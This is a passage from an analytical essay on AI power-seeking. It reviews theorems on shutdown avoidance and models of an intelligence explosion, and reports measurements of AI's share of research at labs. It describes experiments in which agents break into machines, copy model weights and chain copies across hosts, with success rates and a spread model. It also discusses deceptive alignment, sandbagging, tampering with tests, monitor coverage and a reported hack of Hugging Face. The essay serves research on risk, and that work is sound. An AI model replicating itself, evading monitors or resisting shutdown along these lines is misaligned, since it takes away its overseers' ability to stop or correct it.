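Turner and Tadepalli then apply the idea to learning algorithms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player explores rooms and collects treasure. An older algorithm called DQN cannot get out of the first room, so no choice of reward will make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms stays in the first room for a key if keys earn a higher reward than swords, and leaves to fetch a sword if someone swaps the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect by changing their rewards, and so will more often produce agents that seek power. On their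 account, the learning agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect because they could not learn such complex behaviour.

In the same game, the result depends on whether one counts immediate actions or eventual outcomes. The player begins with five possible actions. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If one counts actions, most settings lead to the player's death, because four of the five actions do. If one counts outcomes, most settings keep the player alive, because far more outcomes are possible after climbing down the ladder than after dying. Turner and Tadepalli consider redirection towards outcomes both more useful and more worrying, which is reasonable, since people buy agents to achieve outcomes. But researchers have to study a particular training method to find out whether it allows this kind of redirection.

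A result that holds in "most settings" may also not hold in the one a developer chooses on purpose. Krakovna and Kramar of DeepMind tried to narrow this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) by asking which goals remain possible after training. They call these "training-compatible goals", defined as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

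They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent could have learned to go for either the coin or the end of the level, and nothing in training distinguished the two. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It has never visited any of the states it can now reach, so its training places no limit on the rewards it might attach to them. They take a goal that is consistent with training and makes shutdown the best choice, then swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly. The agent would collect the shutdown reward once but can collect the other repeatedly, so after the swap it prefers to carry on. The new goal still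 fits everything that happened in training. If there are *n* suitable states to swap with, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to *n* goals that favour carrying on, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals counted this way favour carrying on. With three such states that is again three in four, and the fraction rises as the agent becomes more patient and more states qualify.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions. The agent learns a goal, the goal is chosen at random from those compatible with its training, the numbers of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, the agent is patient, and nothing seen in training can be reached from the new situation. The result depends mostly on the random choice of goal, and CoinRun is evidence against that assumption. If the agent had chosen at random from every goal its training allowed, it could have done almost anything in the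 altered levels, but it behaved much as it had before. Learned goals can carry over wrongly, but they do so in patterns that a count of possible goals does not describe.

### Which goals does training produce?

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking, but that we also know designers usually try to specify a good one. They added that finding a reward function that avoids bad power-seeking may still be hard, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

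Thorstad illustrates this point with an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values describes a person who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible, but Thorstad could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more ways to reassign the values so that a crime ranks highest, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, counting the goals that would make an AI system resist shutdown is a poor way to judge how close its training came to producing one.

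This seems to me the most damaging objection. Its weakness is the comparison with a decent person's upbringing, because training does sometimes swap two values, as with the agent that hoarded keys and ignored the chests. But training had closely linked keys and chests, and a random shuffle would have been just as likely to make the agent value a patch of bare floor.

Thorstad also turns the counting argument against itself by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states alongside the three ordinary end states, and all 12 have independent random rewards, the best state is in Dreamland 75 per cent of the time. By this argument, designers could make agents safe simply by adding enough dream states. One could object that a sensible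 agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad agrees, but if an agent groups states by what they are like, we can no longer predict its behaviour by counting them.

One way to defend the conclusion without counting is to look at what training rewards. Bostrom warned about an agent that behaves well only while doing so serves its goal. Such an agent would earn high rewards in training, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that those rewards would reinforce the misaligned goals behind its good behavior.

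If this happens, training strengthens dangerous goals, which is a much better reason for concern than the large number of such goals. But the argument starts with a system that already has misaligned goals and can recognise when people are supervising it. A system that shared its supervisors' goals would earn the same rewards, so rewards alone would not favour the deceptive one.

### Keeping options open and dominating people

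Even an agent that was certain to avoid shutdown might have no interest in controlling people. In Turner and colleagues' theorems, people appear only as part of the environment, if at all. The researchers conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking power in their sense disempowers others.

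Thorstad points out that power in this sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. He thinks shutdown avoidance belongs at a later step in the argument for catastrophe. It helps answer people who say we could simply switch off a system that was trying to disempower us, but it is not evidence that a system would try to do so.

That is correct about domination, but resistance to shutdown would matter on its own because it affects whether people can stop a system in time. A warehouse robot that locks its control panel so that it can keep sorting parcels is not trying to dominate humanity, but its owner may be unable to stop it.

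The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow goes further in his paper "Instrumental Divergence". According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that very capable agents may tend to favour choices that preserve their options, but denies that this leads to disempowering people. A world with fewer independent people may offer an agent fewer possibilities, since it has fewer others to deal with. An agent that tends to preserve its options also need not tend to make them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that showing that agents will seek power in a troubling sense requires further assumptions about what those agents are like and what they want.

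Gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone else, either. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney thinks this changes when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, because each agent's power to get what it wants then depends partly on the others being unable to prevent it. An AI system with harmless goals might have little reason to compete with its owners, whereas one with badly wrong goals would have to overcome their resistance.

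### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney also objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings to support a claim as general as Bostrom's. His version has no step-by-step rewards. The agent makes a series of choices, some with chance results, and cares only about the final outcome. Its preferences are random in the loose sense that no outcome is favored in advance, no pattern of preferences is impossible, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. It always chooses whatever gives it the best result on average.

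In this framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. When one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the better position also lets the agent improve its prospects in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that is still running can choose to do nothing and can usually do other things too. Money and computing power fit it less neatly. Tarsney admits that these results are close to common sense, but they vindicate part of the informal argument without relying on a count of end states.

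But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will tend to prefer. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and this example uses four. In the first position, the agent can choose one outcome to rule out, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can choose one outcome to have a probability of one half, leaving the others at one sixth each.

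An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first position, where it is sure to be satisfied, since the second would satisfy it only five times in six. An agent that likes one outcome and finds the rest worthless should take the second position, which gives it a one-in-two chance of being satisfied instead of one in three. Neither position is simply more powerful, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

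This difficulty shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent of this sort, whatever it wants. Suppose agents in the first position can gamble for absolute power, but get the outcome they like least if they fail. The hard-to-please agent has a one-in-three chance of satisfaction if it stays put, so it should gamble whenever its chance of success is better than one in three. The easy-to-please agent is already sure of satisfaction, so it should refuse any risk. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most such agents, unless they can already expect something very good without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it.

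He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that training might give them values that make them uninterested in power. An agent might also dislike seeking power, as many people do, and his main results do not cover agents with preferences about their own conduct. He thinks the thesis may predict little about how AI systems behave in a world of many strong competitors, where seizing power is dangerous and nobody can hope for much of it. It would predict more if one system got so far ahead of people and other machines that it had a good chance of controlling nearly everything. The usual explanation of how that might happen is that a system could rapidly design much better successors.

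## Whether AI systems will design better successors

A machine that could design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Each new machine would be a better researcher than the last, but the remaining improvements might also be harder to find. Progress would speed up only if the machines' research ability grew faster than the difficulty of improving them further.

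### A model of Good's argument

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of computers can do when running it. If a new version lets the same computers do the work of 2,000 researchers instead of 1,000, S has doubled. Let R be all the research effort that people and machines have ever put into the software. A simple model of the link between the two is

S = R^r

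Every doubling of total research, R, produces r doublings of the software's level, S. Good supposed that machines would take over the research, so in this model R grows at a rate equal to S, which means better software produces research faster.

If r is 1.2, each doubling of quality needs 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the one before. But the AI systems doing the research are now twice as good and work twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.78/2, or about 0.89, times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes about 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last, so doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

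The effect builds up quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | 14.5 years | 53.5 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. They take a little over six years in the top row and more than half a century in the bottom row, even though AI does all the research in both. Fully automating research is therefore not enough for an explosion, a point Good missed.

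Taken literally, an r of 1.2 implies infinitely many doublings in just over nine years. Software can't improve without limit, so r must eventually fall below 1, and the important question is how much the software improves before then. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate the distance to the limits of software separately from r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They also allow for diminishing returns to parallel work, since a thousand copies of the same AI researcher may waste effort trying the same ideas.

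### Is r above 1?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from empirical evidence that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In this model, that means an r above 1. The later paper by Davidson and Houlden is not an independent check because, as they acknowledge, both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, which Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu looked at a 2024 survey of such estimates and called the evidence "imperfect and mixed".

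Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency triples each year, meaning that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds. Research staff and chips for experiments have each roughly tripled every year too. Equal growth rates give an r of 1, the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down.

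The estimate of r depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of that rate, from 2.5-fold a year for only the first stage of training the largest models to tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort still triples each year, r is about 0.8 with 2.5-fold progress and about 2.1 with tenfold progress. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because the companies do not publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

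Past experience with other technologies doesn't settle the matter either. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research effort, because ideas get harder to find. The model predicts this pattern for every value of r, so it isn't evidence against an explosion, although sceptics often treat it as such. If a fixed number of human researchers did all the work, each doubling would take 1.78 times as long as the last even with an r of 1.2. Sceptics would need to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI researchers' ability to find them.

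Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, places the burden of proof on those who claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this claim rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported. The criticism is fair to Good, who never compared the two rates. It has less force against later models, which express the growth assumption as a number that evidence could refute. But the published figures fall on both sides of 1, so Thorstad can still argue that the assumption lacks adequate support.

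### Scarce computing power

To improve AI software, researchers need to train trial models to see which ideas work, and that takes chips. A bakery with one oven can sell more bread by hiring more bakers, but only until the oven is full. After that, more or better bakers make no difference. If AI research is like this, a million AI systems working as researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

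Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with bakers and ovens, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Researchers and computing power would be substitutes if better researchers could learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, perhaps by choosing and designing them more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which description fits, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies can easily replace researchers' work with computing power, they should have used much more of it per employee as its relative price fell. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly they responded. A value above 1 means that computing power and researchers' work are substitutes, and a value below 1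 means that they are complements.

The basic model gave a value of 2.58, so computing power and researchers looked like strong substitutes. A second version counted experiments close in size to the newest models instead of raw computing power. Because the newest models kept growing, each of these experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This version gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and experiments looked like perfect complements, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

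If the inputs are substitutes, an explosion driven by software alone is possible, provided r is above 1. If they are complements, it would happen only if ideas became easier to find as the software improved. In that case, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, estimated some of the wages from job postings and similar sources, and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, but the second version is meant to show what happens when that number changes. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

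Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck argument in general by arguing that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the bottleneck could keep loosening as the software improves. That depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, a tenfold gain in efficiency lets them run ten times as many experiments. But if an experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, the same gain also makes the newest model more powerful, so experiments have to grow with it and a company can run no more of them than before. Researchers at the companies probably know a good deal about which case is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing it with a trial that gives different teams different amounts of staff and computing power, but point out that this would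 be expensive.

AI could also increase the supply of chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops besides the software one, in which AI improves the design and production of chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. These loops could keep progress accelerating after the software loop alone had stalled, but they would be slower because they require new factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

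Some software improvements may also be of little use without larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this, in which a better algorithm helps only if training uses enough computing power. In that case, an AI system that discovered ten years' worth of better algorithms overnight might gain almost nothing until someone built bigger data centres. But progress may have been faster for large models because researchers expected to train larger ones and looked for algorithms that suited them. They might have found different algorithms if the supply of chips had stopped growing.

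### When AI does only part of the research

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. If it does only some, progress may speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each of which uses half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's computing needs to zero, training would still use half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with work whose results take many, such as designing a new kind of model.

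*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that the simple model combines. Better software can make AI researchers cheaper to run, and it can let them take over tasks that previously only people could do. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so a huge supply of cheap AI labour is of limited use while the remaining human tasks slow the whole process. Acceleration then depends on how quickly AI takes over those tasks. The paper's model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could stop the acceleration even if AI took over the tasks quickly.

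Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close today's systems are to a self-sustaining loop, in which AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many different tests. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

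Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the real productivity gain at 9 per cent for each point that a model's score rises. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' labour is only one part of research, so the true average was probably lower.

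But an average would not show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth 19 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is decent evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over the period from early 2025 to mid-2026 as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the next model.

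### Measurements from inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much AI contributes to the company's research, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. As Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* (2026), Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. That share was less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least does large parts of the task under close direction. It does not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

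Anthropic had its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the index, but this bias would have to have grown much larger since February to explain the whole rise.

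The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If research tasks were done one after another, and the 26 per cent led by Claude took no time at all while the rest took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, judged that the model was "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. It added that findings by METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, were consistent with this. Such assessments can rest on little evidence, however. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February 2026 judgement of an earlier model relied mainly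 on a survey of 16 employees.

More recent figures are higher. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, 2026). From July to September, the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Since April, the company's monthly use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding payments in shares. A company selling shares has reasons to present its product as powerful, but it also faces legal penalties for misleading investors.

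Then in November, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times as fast. Engineers who produce 45 times as much code are evidently not making 45 times as much progress, though the estimate is still close to a doubling. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disputes Anthropic's judgement that its newest model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

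METR's estimate can replace the engineers' fourfold figure in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. A 1.9-fold speed-up over 16 index points comes to about 4 per cent per point, and a threefold speed-up to about 7 per cent, both well below 15 per cent. The newest model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower these figures further. But like the original result, they are averages, so a recent increase might not show up in them.

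People have become one of the main things slowing AI research down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff struggled to review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The company called this a case of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the speed of the whole. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The company could easily remove part of this delay by letting agents carry on without asking, but that would also remove some of the human supervision.

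OpenAI has made a narrower claim than Anthropic. In September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work. This too was the company's own measurement. The technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement, which would be hard to explain if each AI system were much better than the last at helping to build its successor.

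In an independent check in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Even so, this is better evidence about complete research projects than the amount of code a company produces.

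The usual explanation for such failures is that AI systems lack judgement about what is worth trying. There is some evidence that their judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions made by Claude and by human researchers during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. If the trend continues, agents may soon need less help with longer projects. A paper by 22 researchers published on 28 September 2026 mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long projects by mid-2028.

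Public tests add little evidence on this question. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that success rates on this test rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later, but says that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) agrees that such tests may not reflect real research. It proposes that companies also track how much of their research spending goes on capital instead of labour, and whether human oversight is keeping up.

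*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows mathematically that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop of AI systems designing better successors can sustain itself. A company that triples its staff and chips every year can improve its models quickly with no help from AI. And if each new model takes a long time to train before it can contribute, a strong loop may look unimpressive at first. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may therefore be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on the information companies choose to release.

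### Why better successors matter for control

Faster progress would give people less time to discover that a system was seeking control and to respond, though it would not itself make any system seek control. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, a six-month safety test started at the outset finishes well before the software doubles. The tenth doubling takes about four months, so by then the software would double again before the same test ended. Cunningham and colleagues list this shortage of time for technical and social safeguards among the main dangers of a sudden acceleration.

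The shortage matters most for a system that, like the chess robot, behaves well only because it expects that resisting would fail. When ability rises slowly, people may see clumsy, failed attempts before a successful one. A large jump in ability from one model to the next could mean that the first attempt succeeds.

An acceleration might also be narrow and still matter for control. Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely near-term acceleration would be concentrated in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, while messier work improves slowly. Breaking into computers resembles programming, and an attempt usually clearly succeeds or fails. AI systems could therefore become much better at unauthorised access without becoming much better at running a company or persuading voters. That would support the claim that AI systems will be able to take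 control of machines more than the claim that they will displace people.

Successors might also inherit unwanted goals. According to the share-sale filing that Rai describes, Anthropic uses Claude to run experiments, generate training data, write and review code, and automate evaluations and safety audits. Suppose one version of a model has learned to pass tests by tampering with them. If it writes training examples for the next version, some may contain the same trick. If it also checks the next version's work, it may miss the trick or have learned not to report it. This could happen without anyone intending it or the model planning ahead.

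A system that did plan ahead might pass on its goals deliberately. Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals applies to successors too, since a successor with the same goals would go on pursuing them. But a misaligned system would have the same difficulty as its developers in training a more capable system to share its goals, because the available methods often produce different ones. If it could not rely on those methods, it might prefer not to build a successor, as Good suspected of his selfish machine. That is somewhat reassuring if the system is cautious, but the system would also have a motive to do the research badly while appearing to cooperate.

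People can use the same AI labour to make successors safer. Raj reports that in one week in July 2026, safety received about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the computing power used for research driven by AI. Anthropic calls the estimates conservative and warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. If AI speeds up safety work as much as other work, safeguards need not fall behind. But it may speed up safety work less, because AI research agents seem to do best when results are easy to check, and checking a safety result is often harder than checking whether a program runs faster.

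Human oversight of this work already depends heavily on other AI systems. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor examines every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the records afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 of them, or one to two in every thousand, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person, so people look closely at roughly one record in every one to two million. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

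Companies can still interrupt the process. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. The hack was visible outside the company, but a fault in training data or in a safety audit might not be. Eth and Davidson recommend that companies watch for early signs of an intelligence explosion and put strong technical safeguards in place before they automate AI research. Anthropic has gone further and called for a global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced systems, with a way to verify compliance.

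## Controlled tests of whether systems can take over other machines

An AI system can keep running after its operators shut it off only if it has somewhere else to run. Replicating onto another machine takes five steps: gaining access to another computer, obtaining enough computing power to run a model, copying the weights across, starting the copy, and keeping it running after someone notices. The first step takes hacking skill. The next three are closer to ordinary IT work, which can fail because of mundane problems such as a full disk or the wrong version of a program. The last depends largely on what the defenders do. Because every step is necessary, a model that is very good at breaking into computers can still fail to replicate.

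Researchers have mostly tested these steps by telling an agent to carry them out, which measures ability rather than inclination.

### Tests of the separate parts

Early tests examined whether an AI system could copy itself to another machine once given access, not whether it could break in. In 2025 Pan and colleagues gave direct access to a second machine to an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent produced a working copy of itself there in 70 per cent of attempts.

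RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the steps but scores them one at a time. Its 20 groups of tasks involve obtaining resources and a model's weights, setting the model up on new hardware and keeping it there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task. This is generous, because a model with a 7 per cent chance on each attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Separate scores also don't show how failures add up over a sequence of steps. The models struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long periods, as Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së* reports.

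Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that models' scores on self-replication tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The direction of the change is more informative than the scores themselves, because scoring 60 per cent on AISI's tasks does not mean a model has a 60 per cent chance of replicating on the open internet.

In a test by Shanghai AI Laboratory, more AI models managed to copy a service than to keep it from being shut down. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, told agents to keep the service available on a cluster of computers while an automatic process kept removing running copies of it. The agents already had access to the cluster, and the cluster's own software did the copying. Of 21 model variants, most of them from 2025 or earlier, 18 launched at least one new copy in some of their runs, but only seven ever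 moved the service out of the process's reach. Several kept adding copies where the process was deleting them.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Palisade Research combined the steps in experiments reported by Air and colleagues. In the basic experiment, the agent ran on one simulated machine and the target on another, connected by a closed network. The target hosted a web application with one deliberate flaw. The agent was given a single instruction to break in and install a complete working model on the target, and nobody helped it after that. Air and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 runs across all the variations.

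The researchers scored each run on eight milestones. Four covered breaking in: finding the web application, obtaining login details, logging in, and gaining full administrative control. The other four covered copying the model: finding its files, transferring its weights, starting it on the target, and getting a reply from the new copy. A run counted as a success only if the new copy replied.

In tests by Air and colleagues, open-weight models copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT on their own servers, so these models could not copy themselves, and the team had them copy the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead.

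| Model | Copied | Runs refused | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
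| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

Refusals greatly affect some of these figures, but they are a weak safeguard. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

The rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months came from better IT work after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but usually failed afterwards, mostly while transferring the weights. Opus 4.6 was much better at this stage. The open-weight models also often failed after breaking in but before producing a working copy. Air and colleagues attribute most of these later failures to slow transfers and overfull working memory, which are easier to fix than a lack of skill.

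The researchers then tested whether a copy could itself attack another machine. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. The model broke into the second machine, copied over its own weights, its software and the instruction, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different security flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. This shows that a copy can continue the chain, but one success is not enough to estimate how often that would happen. If each hop succeeded 33 per cent of the time, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries.

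The targets were easy to break into. Each had one easily exploited flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. The agent was given the target's address, so it never had to find one, and every target had the expensive graphics chips (GPUs) that a large model needs. Whether Qwen could spread across the internet would depend partly on how many machines like these exist.

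### How many targets a copy needs

Suppose each copy tries *n* targets before somebody shuts it down, and a share *p* of those attempts produces a new copy that carries on the attack. Each copy then leaves

R = n × p

successors on average. The population grows only if R is above 1, which is also the condition for an infection to spread through a population of people.

In the runs in which each copy launched the next attack by itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 attempts, excluding refusals, or about 6 per cent. R passes 1 when a copy tries 17 targets, all as weak as the ones in the laboratory. If every attempt is independent and the process starts from one copy, the results are:

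| Targets tried per copy | R | Average number of copies in the tenth generation | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.006 | certain |
| 17 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 96% |
| 34 | 2.04 | about 1,250 | 18% |

With 17 targets per copy, the line still almost always ends, because a little bad luck among the first few copies is enough to end it. Doubling either the number of targets or the success rate alone would make the line much more likely to survive.

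The 6 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 32 attempts. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 per cent, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 5 to 58 targets. At the 33 per cent success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved on its first hop, the break-even point would be just over three targets. The formula can't use the 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, because Opus copied Qwen rather than itself, and attacks from the second generation onwards would succeed at Qwen's rate.

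Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could work through 17 targets in less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, so time would not be the main obstacle. They expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding enough machines that are reachable, badly protected and equipped with suitable GPUs, but they did not test this. The copies would also compete with one another for the same machines, so *n* would fall as the population grew.

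### A worm that adapts to its targets

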